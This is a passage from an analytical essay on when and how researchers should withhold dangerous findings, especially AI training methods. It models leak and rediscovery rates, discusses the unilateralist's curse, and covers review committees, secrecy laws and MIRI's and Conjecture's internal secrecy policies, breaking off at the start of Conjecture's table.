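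The paper also contained a mathematical mistake. On some of Grimes's curves for groups whose members die off, the probability that the secret had already come out fell over time. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula a few weeks later. The results for groups of constant size, which are the ones that matter for a laboratory, still stood. The formula for those groups never allows more than one expected leak a year, which makes no difference for a group of fifty but means that a million conspirators would still take about three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure.

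The bigger doubt is whether scandals resemble infohazards. Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the three scandals in the table, were all revealing abuses. A researcher who withholds a training trick isn't covering up a wrong, so her colleagues have less reason to blow the whistle, though they might still talk to show off or impress a new employer. One of them could also tell a friend from a rival company over dinner, and the laboratory may never find out. Rates based on scandals that reached the newspapers miss leaks of that kind.

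### How soon somebody else finds it

Public-key cryptography shows how much the two risks can differ. It allows people to send each other secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, and much of the internet's security depends on it. Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented it first and kept it secret. Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* gives the dates of their internal reports, which can be compared with those of the open publications.

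| Discovery | GCHQ report | Open publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| That such a system is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | about 6 years 5 months |
| A system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | about 3 years 4 months |
| A simple way to agree on a key (Diffie–Hellman) | August 1976 | November 1976 | about 3 months |

The last gap looks shorter than it was, because Malcolm Williamson wrote up his key-exchange method long after he thought of it. Ellis was one of the inventors, so his account is an insider's, but *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, on Schneier on Security, reports that experts believe the agency's claims.

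GCHQ did not reveal until 1997 that it had been the first to discover public-key cryptography, according to the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. It had kept the idea secret for 27 years, which counts against MadHatter's first premise, and Grimes's data lacks cases of this kind. Yet for the last twenty of those years, GCHQ was hiding little more than the fact that it had been first. Outsiders had discovered the idea independently, so better discipline among GCHQ's staff could not have kept it secret.

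Ellis's account also suggests why the first step took outsiders so long. In the 1960s everyone, including Ellis, thought secure communication obviously needed a shared secret, so nobody had reason to look for an alternative. Then he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone. It proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line to drown out the speaker for any eavesdropper, then subtract the noise at his own end. The scheme was impractical, but it worked without a shared secret. Ellis wondered one night whether ordinary encryption could do the same, and within minutes he proved that in principle it could.

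GCHQ took nearly four more years to find a practical method. Researchers who published openly took ten months to make the equivalent step, from the general idea to RSA. There were probably more of them, and they may have been luckier, but they also knew from the start that the problem was worth attacking, which is an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

### Putting the two risks together

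A simple formula combines leaks and rediscovery. Suppose that n people know a secret, that each leaks it at an average rate of λ times a year, and that outsiders rediscover it at an average rate of r times a year. The rates add up, so over any short period the secret's risk of ending is (nλ + r) multiplied by the length of the period. The chance that it survives for t years is then

exp(−(nλ + r)t).

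Suppose λ is 0.002, an invented value that gives each keeper about a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking in a year. It is about eight times the highest rate in Grimes's table and about half the rate from counting only the 28 hair examiners. The next table compares fifty keepers with five, first for a secret that outsiders are likely to rediscover soon and then for one that they are not.

| Rediscovery rate r | Keepers n | Chance of lasting 2 years | Average life |
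|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 a year | 50 | 45% | 2.5 years |
| 0.3 a year | 5 | 54% | 3.2 years |
| 0.02 a year | 50 | 79% | 8.3 years |
| 0.02 a year | 5 | 94% | 33 years |

The RSA example implies a rate of about 0.3, since an event that happens 0.3 times a year takes a little over three years on average, though one example can't establish a rate. If r is near 0.3, telling five people instead of fifty adds only about nine months to the secret's average life, and the holder loses forty-five people who might have worked on a remedy. If r is 0.02, the same restriction adds 25 years. An organisation should therefore estimate the rediscovery rate before deciding how tightly to guard a finding. If the rate is high, it will usually do better to put its effort into preparing for the secret to come out.

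The formula is "memoryless", as Grimes describes his own model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. A secret that has lasted ten years is as likely to end next year as a new one. For real secrets, that likelihood can change over time. Projects take on staff, so n rises, and the rediscovery rate can change too, sometimes because of what the keepers do. Some leaks also don't depend on n. A thief who copies a server gets the secret whether five people know it or fifty, so a careful user would add a separate rate for theft.

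### How silence can inform a rival

Nuclear physicists tried to keep a dangerous discovery secret just before the Second World War. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the story from their letters and interviews. In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee in New York, heard that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard urged him to keep such work quiet.

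On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would cable if they decided to. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, saying that he was working on fission but not mentioning secrecy. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Physicists at Columbia had found the same thing within weeks of the French. Szilard got them to hold back their papers, and at the end of March his friends cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Physicists would send their papers to the journals as usual, to record who was first, but the journals would delay printing them, and cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival American group in Washington agreed. The French refused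 because they doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and they worried that a competitor would get the credit, which would make it hard for them to raise money for nuclear power research. They also thought the secret was already out, because an American news service had reported in February that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium. Those neutrons were of a different kind, and there were too few of them to sustain a chain reaction.

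The French overestimated how many rivals they had. Weart found that only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, but the French believed, partly because of Fermi's letter, that laboratories everywhere were chasing the same result. Joliot's team published an estimate of the number of neutrons in April, mistakenly believing that someone else would publish it anyway. In response, scientists in Britain and Germany promptly warned their governments, and both countries started official research programmes.

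Secrecy worked better the next year. By the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down inside a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the number secret, but he did so when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, of which they never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The Germans had the idea and the equipment but lacked a published number that would have shown them their mistake. Rediscovery can fail even when a capable rival tries. The secrecy also left the British, who were allies, believing that carbon was an unlikely choice.

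In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him every paper on fission before printing it, and within weeks his committee controlled the whole field's publications. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist then serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded from their absence that Western scientists were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin, according to Scientific Russia's short profile of him, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. His letter was one of several warnings. The Wilson Center, which has published documents from the Soviet programme, says that Stalin's scientists and intelligence reports both prodded him into starting a small weapons project in late 1942 or early 1943.

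Breit's censorship reduced leaks but may have raised r, because an expert reader could infer from it that there was something to find. Flerov noticed the censorship because papers in a busy field had suddenly stopped appearing. An AI laboratory that has always published its training methods would create a similar gap if it stopped publishing one of them. It could make the gap harder to see by withholding some ordinary results all along, or by continuing to publish on closely related topics.

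### How quickly others could find an AI method

How quickly others rediscover an AI method depends on how many people can look for it and how much computing power they need. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provides some evidence on both, though its main subject is how governments could enforce a ban on certain AI research. It cites a 2025 estimate by Barnett that about half of the new algorithms behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Most people don't own eight of these Nvidia data-centre chips, but a university department or a small company could easily afford them. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable.

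This makes it harder to keep an idea secret if finding it takes few resources, and it weakens MadHatter's claim that every danger has a step that governments can regulate. But a small group might find a method and never learn how good it is. According to Scher, people in the industry report that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly, and recent research suggests that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. To confirm a method's value, the group would need far more chips, which are much easier to notice and regulate. The most valuable secret may be the result of a large and expensive test, since few outsiders can repeat it.

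Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI, with a possible range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. If 20,000 of them each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a given trick in a year, the rediscovery rate is 0.2 per year and the secret lasts about five years on average, barring leaks. If AI systems take over much of the research, as Scher expects, the number of searchers could rise very quickly, because anyone with enough chips can run more copies. Ten times as many equally good searchers would cut the average to six months. A forecast that treats r as constant is therefore likely to be too optimistic about any AI secret meant to last for years.

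The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download, is an unreliable measure of how long AI secrets last because it mixes together several things. The developers of an open model may have discovered a method independently, learned it from a rival's former employee, trained their model on a closed model's answers, or bought more chips. They may also have known the method all along but lacked the computing power to use it. A state agency that steals a method has no reason to release an open model, so the theft would not show up in the lag. Commey's figure of about a year for sophisticated adversaries to find a substitute for a withheld model is an assumption, so it doesn't settle the question either.

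### What a delay of months can buy

The end of a secret doesn't immediately give everyone the capability it protected. According to *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb*, the United States built its first bombs six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. By then, Soviet scientists had known for years that a bomb was worth attempting, but building one also required uranium, factories and trained staff. AI methods that need enormous computing power face a similar bottleneck. The bottleneck is much smaller for a technique that makes training cheaper, because it reduces the resources people need.

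The company with the software flaw needs to keep it secret only briefly, and may not be able to do so for long. Suppose outsiders with similar AI systems find the flaw at a rate of two a year. If the company waits the customary 90 days, the chance that nobody else has found it by then is about 61 per cent. If the maintainers finish their fix in two weeks and release it at once, the chance is about 93 per cent. Releasing the fix quickly helps far more here than any rule about who may know the details. Once the fix is public, attackers can study it to identify the flaw, so the organisations that run the program have to install it promptly.

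The researcher's position is harder because nobody can issue a fix for her training method. Suppose that she and four colleagues know it, with a rediscovery rate of 0.2 and the same invented leak rate as before. The method then has a 90 per cent chance of staying secret for six months, but this matters only if somebody would have done harm with it during that time. If a dangerous system is five years away, the method has about a 35 per cent chance of still being secret by then. In the other 65 per cent of cases, developers will have learned the method in time to use it, and her silence will have delayed the system by little or nothing.

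Even if the secret holds, other developers can compensate by buying more chips. Her method halves the computation needed, so developers who double their computing every year would reach the same point without it a year later. A 35 per cent chance of a year's delay is worth about four months on average, and that is the most her silence could achieve on these assumptions. That would be a lot for one person to give everyone working on AI safety, but it is less impressive if her own group must also go without a year of cheaper experiments. She can also revisit the decision. If several papers close to her idea appear at the next two conferences, her estimate of r should go up and the value of waiting should go down.

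Delay helps most when the danger would continue year after year and no remedy is near, as with Byrnes's pandemic recipe. If publishing it would lead to one attempt every ten years, then every six months of secrecy prevents a twentieth of an attempt on average, whether or not vaccines improve in the meantime. That is a large benefit when an attempt could cause a pandemic, so keeping the recipe secret does some good even if it eventually gets out.

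The biology testers are dealing with this kind of danger, but keeping their transcripts secret offers little protection. The volunteers have already seen the material, so they are keepers too, along with the testers and the developer's staff. More importantly, people who never see the transcripts can ask the same public model similar questions and produce their own. The rediscovery rate stays high until the developer changes how the model answers, and it may never fall if the weights are already public. Restricting access to the transcripts gives the developer only a little time to make that change.

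## Choosing who decides whether to withhold

So far the researcher with the cheaper training method has judged alone how dangerous it is, how soon others might find it, and how long to stay quiet. She understands the method better than anyone, but she is a poor sole judge of whether to publish it. Publication would help her career, and having a secret has its own appeal. She may also be wrong. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively.

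*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Rotblat's story to illustrate a further problem. Even if every discoverer were selfless and sensible, several people may hold the same secret, and it takes only one of them to release it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose some scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. All of them meant well, but the most optimistic one's opinion decided the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. A harmful act happens too often when any one of many people can do it alone.

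Let N people each be able to publish a finding that would do more harm than good, and let each have a probability p of wrongly thinking otherwise. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing a finding that should be withheld, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

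How often someone releases a harmful finding depends on how harmful it is and how hard the harm is to judge. In the model, each person's estimate of a finding's value is the true value plus a random error. With five people and a typical error of one unit, someone releases a finding that does half a unit of net harm 84 per cent of the time, and one that does two units 11 per cent of the time. So the curse mostly leads to the release of only slightly harmful findings, provided people are fairly good at judging harm. If the typical error doubles, someone releases the finding that does two units of harm 58 per cent of the time. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, expects this kind of disagreement about small chances of enormous harm. There is little data on such risks, so people have to rely on theoretical models that lead them to very different conclusions.

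The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one person can block a decision. A laboratory might require ten people to approve every publication as a precaution. If each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless paper, and they judge independently, the laboratory will block about 40 per cent of its harmless papers.

The next table compares four rules, assuming that each person is wrong 5 per cent of the time in either direction.

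| Rule | Chance of publishing a harmful finding | Chance of blocking a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten can publish | 40% | almost none |
| Any one of ten can veto | almost none | 40% |
| One person decides for everyone | 5% | 5% |
| A majority of three decides for everyone | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A group that withholds a finding by mistake can still publish it later, but mistaken publication can't be undone. This is a reason to lean somewhat towards vetoes, provided that someone later reviews the decision to withhold.

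### Voting, deference and consultation

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The obvious way to do this is for everyone concerned to share what they know and discuss it. With an infohazard this may be impossible, because the question is whether to share the information at all. The discoverer also may not know who the others are.

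She can also correct for the curse without contacting anyone. Sensible bidders at an auction know that the winner is usually the person who most overestimated the item, so they bid less than they think it is worth. A discoverer's decision to publish makes a difference only if everyone else who could publish has chosen not to. She should therefore estimate the finding's probable value on the assumption that she is the most optimistic person in the group. In one version of the model, where the typical error is again one unit, each of two people should publish only if she estimates the net benefit at more than 0.54 units. With four people, the threshold rises to one unit. Because agents can make this correction, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, calls it a mistake to think that the curse affects all agents. But hardly anyone can quantify the value of a real finding,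 and Bostrom and colleagues admit that the method will often be unworkable.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" also suggests a simpler approach, in which people keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, since only one person's mistakes would then count. A majority vote is better because it also corrects individual errors. A whole field can sometimes decide together in a similar way. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They kept to this until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. If no real vote is possible, a discoverer can imagine one, and publish only if she thinks most of the people able to publish would be in favour.

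The result of a vote depends on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the project was a bad idea never acquired the ability. This applies strongly to AI, since people who fear rapid progress are less likely to spend their careers making training cheaper. An imaginary vote among everyone likely to discover the researcher's method would probably favour publication, while a vote among alignment researchers might not. Bostrom and colleagues also consider including everyone the decision would affect, but leave the question open.

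Votes are also less useful when the voters think alike. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, imagined a population in which 90 per cent of people take their opinion from the same guru. Their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a whole research community shares the same mistaken belief, no vote within that community can reduce its error rate below 2 per cent, so adding one outsider may be more useful than adding several more colleagues.

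The post argues that the world has too little unilateral action, because people already face strong pressure to conform and history has many examples of people who did good by defying it, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have done badly in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most of his peers with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. One commenter replied that many of those peers had taken part in what the papers revealed, so they were not neutral judges of the common good. A company's employees would not be neutral either if they voted on whether to reveal that its model had failed a safety test.

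The post also says that people who want others to hold back should point to specific harms, which is a fair demand of anyone who cites the curse to silence a colleague. Armstrong's position is in between. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if it might have side effects, because later trials can catch them. Armstrong worries about the curse mainly with rare catastrophes, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where society has no such protection. In 2016 he gave future AI as an example of all three. A training method goes through no trials after publication, so the researcher has to find critics beforehand.

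Consulting two people and accepting the majority's verdict would cut her chance of a mistake from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent. At the invented leak rate used earlier, telling two more people would add about 0.4 per cent a year to the risk that the secret gets out. A larger danger is that either of them might publish alone. If all three acted on their own judgement, the chance of wrongly releasing the finding would be 14 per cent, so she should get the other two to promise to respect the vote before she tells them what the finding is about. If ten teams made the same discovery and each followed this procedure, the chance that at least one wrongly published would fall from 40 per cent to 7 per cent, even if the teams never learned of one another.

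### A review committee for infohazards

An informal vote leaves no record, and the discoverer may choose friends who agree with her. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a formal procedure as part of a wider set of rules for research practice. These rules reverse the infohazard doctrine's default, so that researchers should release their code, data and models and need a committee's approval to withhold anything.

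The committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the relevant field. When the necessary knowledge is proprietary, a company or institute may use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but it still needs a named external reviewer if the research claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. When people will use the research to justify deploying a system or making policy, Navaie requires a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve experiments on human subjects.

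For each restriction the members complete and sign a form with five parts. They describe who could misuse the material, how and on what scale, and then estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be. They consider whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, choose a level of disclosure, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. The four levels are:

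| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, evaluation tools, overall results and a summary of what remains uncertain |
| L1, public with redactions | The same material without the prompts, model weights or attack details that could add to capabilities |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who will replicate or attack the work |
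| L3, delayed release | The fact of the restriction and the reason for it now, and the material when the risk has fallen or protections exist |

A public log then records the level, the categories of material withheld, the re-evaluation date and the names of the members who signed. Anyone can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, the committee wasn't independent enough, or the restriction has continued past its re-evaluation date. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the first decision.

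The re-evaluation date is probably the most useful of these features, because it gives people a regular chance to undo a mistaken veto. Publishing the members' names should also make them more careful. But the committee meets only when somebody wants to withhold something. A researcher who wrongly believes her finding is harmless will publish it without calling a meeting, so the procedure guards against needless secrecy but does little about the unilateralist's curse. Navaie also doesn't specify a voting rule. If all three members must sign, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the committee will reject a necessary restriction 14 per cent of the time.

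The log could create an attention hazard too. Georgy Flerov inferred the American bomb project from missing articles, and a rival who read a log entry would learn that something had been withheld without having to notice a gap. Navaie expects that people can disclose that a restriction exists, and the basic reason for it, without defeating it. That is plausible for model weights or transcripts, since knowing that they exist doesn't reveal their contents, but less plausible for a simple idea that an expert could guess from the log entry and the rest of the paper.

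Navaie argues that alignment research needs more outside checking because it has so little. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external adversarial test of its main claim. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 0 to 27.8 per cent, and Navaie concludes that the practice cannot be common. However, Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so it is unknown whether a second reader would have agreed. The study would also miss any replication done after a paper appeared, because the paper could not cite it. A larger study, with two coders and at least 30 papers, is in progress.

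Navaie also audited eight influential papers, and writes in the summary that independent verification scored near zero in every group. This is an exaggeration, because the audit's table gives three of the four groups average scores between 0.75 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. The audit still suggests that outside checks are rare, since a score of 1 means strong internal checks and no outside ones. Neither study tried out the review committee, so the procedure is untested. Navaie describes the whole code as a well-specified proposal that still needs validation.

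### Secrecy by law

Unlike a vote or a committee, which binds only the people who accept it, a government can bind everyone in its territory. In *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе. Чего на самом деле боится американская разведка*, Antipov (2026) reports that the director of the CIA compared powerful AI to nuclear weapons at a conference in Washington, less than three weeks after the US government had made Anthropic close access to its two most powerful models.

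Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who creates it, Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*. Other information normally becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. The definition of this "Restricted Data", quoted in the encyclopedia article *Born secret*, also covers the production of nuclear material and its use to generate energy, but excludes information that officials have declassified. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

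People who communicate such information can go to prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The government can also ask a court to stop them in advance, as it did in 1979 when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used publicly available information, but the government argued that the danger lay in putting certain concepts together for the first time. The judge granted a preliminary injunction with some apprehension, but the magazine eventually published. Bostrom and colleagues treat the case as an example of the unilateralist's curse, because four governments were thought to know the secret and each had chosen to keep it.

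Zhang and Henderson think the Act may already apply to an AI model that can reproduce nuclear secrets. The Act might restrict only the model's answers if the model runs only on its developer's servers, but it might restrict the weights if anyone can download them. A similar law for AI research would go much further and restrict methods of building capable systems, whatever their use.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is less sweeping. It lets the government prohibit publication of patent applications that have national security implications, so officials examine inventions one at a time. According to timothywiney's Substack post *State Secrets and Mafia Tactics*, these secrecy orders need renewing every year but can last for decades. The Act gives the government much less control over inventors who never apply for a patent, and many AI researchers post their results online instead.

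Scher cites both laws as precedents for reviewing AI research before publication, under an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The agreement would limit computer chips, but developers could get round the limits if researchers kept finding ways to do more with the same chips, so it would also ban some research. Organisations likely to do banned research would have to register their plans for related work and submit the results before publishing them. Inspectors, perhaps helped by automated classifiers, would check for banned research. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations and make it harder for violators to plead ignorance. Scher admits that predicting where research will lead is inherently difficult, and leaves open which research to ban.

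The best argument for state review is that it restrains all the discoverers at once. Szilard's plan to delay papers on fission failed because one French team refused to join, and a law could have stopped that team. State review also removes the penalty for caution, since a laboratory that withholds a useful method no longer loses ground to competitors who would have published it. And officials with access to intelligence reports may know whether an adversary already has the method, which researchers can usually only guess.

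However, state review would take away much scientific freedom. Computer scientists often work semi-publicly, in code repositories that anyone can read, and Scher says this would have to change for high-risk research. Scher also warns that officials could misuse such powers for surveillance, political repression and the suppression of legitimate work.

Even honest officials are likely to classify too much. People blame a censor for letting a dangerous paper through but rarely hear about the harmless ones she blocks, so she has a strong incentive to use her veto. After the war, nuclear researchers often could not tell what they were free to publish or even discuss. Cliffipedia's *Born secret* quotes a complaint from the time about "the intolerable fear that publication of every research finding is a violation" of the law. Unnecessary secrets are also slow to disappear. The Federation of American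 Scientists (2012) still had to include defunct nuclear depots in its list of things the government could declassify.

Researchers would face the same uncertainty if officials didn't publish their criteria. The American government now asks leading AI companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, but has said it won't publish the details of its framework, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that it was unclear even which models the framework covers. This system reviews models rather than research papers, but a researcher who had to guess what a censor would allow might stop publishing useful work to be safe.

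Enforcement would be difficult because many advances need only a few chips and, as Scher notes, the secrets are often small pieces of knowledge. Scher thinks criminalising frontier research might still cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the estimate speculative. A national law would also leave other countries free to allow the research. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this recreates the curse among nations, since the most optimistic government decides for everyone. Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments may do better to intervene at later stages. Phillips drew a similar lesson from his own design and called for stronger safeguards on plutonium.

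### The training method under each arrangement

The researcher and four colleagues know about the cheaper training method. If any of them may publish it, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that it gets out is 23 per cent. If each has a veto, and the same 5 per cent chance of wrongly using it, the chance that a harmless method is withheld is also 23 per cent. A majority vote reduces both errors to about 0.1 per cent, but only if the five make their mistakes independently. They work together in a small organisation and have probably read the same arguments about AI risk, so they should bring in an outsider. Someone at a large laboratory could best judge whether the method is already in use, but would also have the strongest motive to take it back to an employer. An academic who knows the published work on training and is not building a model might be a safer choice.

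Navaie's procedure might not bring in a reviewer from outside the organisation. The researcher's paper is about why models learn some skills late, and she doesn't claim that it prevents catastrophic failures. The organisation could therefore argue that its own safety team is expert enough, and appoint a colleague from another project as the independent reviewer. If the committee did approve a restriction, L1 would suit her because she would have to leave out only the reordering trick. L2 would let a vetted group with more chips test whether the trick works on large models, but that experiment is capabilities research, and more people would know the result. The log entry should say that she has withheld some training details, without mentioning that they halve the cost.

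A law that made AI methods secret from their creation would decide whether to withhold a method before the researcher who found it could misjudge the question. But she might break that law by asking a colleague whether the method was dangerous, so the law could discourage the consultation that makes mistakes less likely. She could also break it unknowingly if she found the method while studying something else.

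Under the agreement Scher describes, the researcher would have registered a study of late learning, and inspectors would first see the trick when she submitted her paper. They could then stop her and anyone else who submitted the same idea from publishing it. That would protect against other discoverers far better than a vote among five colleagues, although it would not stop a team that worked in secret. No such agreement exists, so for now she can only organise her own decision well. She can include at least one outsider in the vote, record the reasons in writing, and set a date about six months away for the same people to reconsider it.

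## Keeping secrets inside a group without losing good judgement

A vote that includes an outsider and a review after six months may be enough for one training method. An organisation that expects to make such discoveries regularly needs standing rules, so that its staff know what they can tell their colleagues. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted a short rule in 2018, and Conjecture published a much longer one in 2022. Both organisations wanted to prevent the spread of ideas that could speed up AI, but secrecy also shuts out people who might notice a mistake.

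### MIRI's rule of 2018

In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that the institute would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because release would help safety in some specific way. At the time, AI researchers routinely posted their papers online for free before peer review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI's decision the most extreme reaction yet.

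Soares set out his reasons in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018). MIRI was mostly doing what he called deconfusion, which meant looking for clear ways to think about problems that nobody could yet state precisely. One product of this work was logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. Machine learning researchers had no practical use for it, and Soares didn't expect them to have one, but he worried about where such ideas might lead.

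Soares described two possibilities for MIRI's ideas. They might be like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of the largest possible rounding error. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI should spread ideas of that kind as widely as possible. Or they might be like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph but which researchers relied on to develop the neural networks that can. Publishing ideas of that kind might speed up AI, and it could take years to find out. Soares concluded that MIRI should be prepared to delay publication for a very long time. He also noted that the danger would be smaller if deep learning was already close to producing human-level AI, since MIRI's theories would then have little time to influence it.

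His other reasons had less to do with danger. MIRI's researchers, Soares included, had noticed themselves flinching away from new ideas before working out whether they were safe to share. When MIRI set up retreats and rooms where everyone knew that nothing would leave, they reported thinking more freely. Under the new rule, researchers could discuss an idea with colleagues first and had to worry about its effects only before sharing it outside MIRI. Writing for outsiders also took time, and few outsiders seemed to benefit. Soares compared MIRI's unfinished work to Michael Faraday's journals, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced the physics to a few equations.

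So the rule was partly a way to get people talking. This is an unusual and fairly good argument for secrecy, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers were reporting on themselves, and a retreat changes more than who hears the conversation. Many of them moved to the countryside and lived together during the pandemic, and MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that they found surprisingly large benefits in the quiet and the company. The quiet and the company may also explain some of the benefits of meeting in private.

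Soares admitted that the rule would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems. He considered this a real drawback but an acceptable one, because people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood them anyway. If he was right, MIRI lost less criticism than it might seem, but it also gave up the chance to find better critics later.

### What came of MIRI's secret research

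In December 2019 MIRI said its main research was making steady progress, but with disappointing concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It had tried to find a new basis for building AI that people could align, without relying on the methods, such as gradient descent, that train modern neural networks. He wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He also thought the work had gone too slowly, which is weak evidence against the hope that secrecy would speed it up.

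It would be unfair to blame the secrecy for the failure. Most ambitious research fails, Soares did not list secrecy among the possible causes, and nobody knows how an open version of the project would have done. A MIRI employee later described a research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, as absolutely the right bet even though it had produced "(essentially) nothing".

Secrecy did reduce how much other people could learn from the failure. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the EA Forum, complains that in some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried, what failed, or how. A student who has a similar idea today knows that MIRI lost hope in something like it, but can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is correct. MIRI may still have a reason for caution, since an idea that fails to make AI safe could help make it capable. But a short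 account of why the theory looked promising and where it failed might have saved somebody else a few years.

Donors had a similar problem. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked for a list of its recent work and what each project had cost. For projects too dangerous to describe, the reader would have settled for the hours spent, the general type, and whether the project was still running. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI was silent less out of fear of speeding up AI than people assumed. The employee said that this fear was why MIRI had made its research closed by default, but that it didn't publish exhaustive lists because it wanted the freedom to try strange things without justifying each one.

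This candid answer describes a problem for any organisation with a secrecy policy. Outsiders who know that it hides some things because they are dangerous will tend to assume that danger explains every gap in what it shares. An organisation less frank than MIRI could leave that assumption uncorrected.

In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. It now thinks being candid about its views is a good default, and it has recently published a book for the general public. The 2018 rule matters much less now that MIRI mainly wants people to listen to it.

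### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture's policy goes further than MIRI's announcement because it also restricts what the company's own staff may tell each other. It covers anything that could speed up the development of powerful AI, even Conjecture's interest in a published technique for training networks faster, because revealing that interest would be an attention hazard.

The policy has a separate rule for each level of secrecy.

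| Level | Who may know | How a project becomes more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list, who may include outsiders | Every member of the project and the infohazard coordinator must agree |
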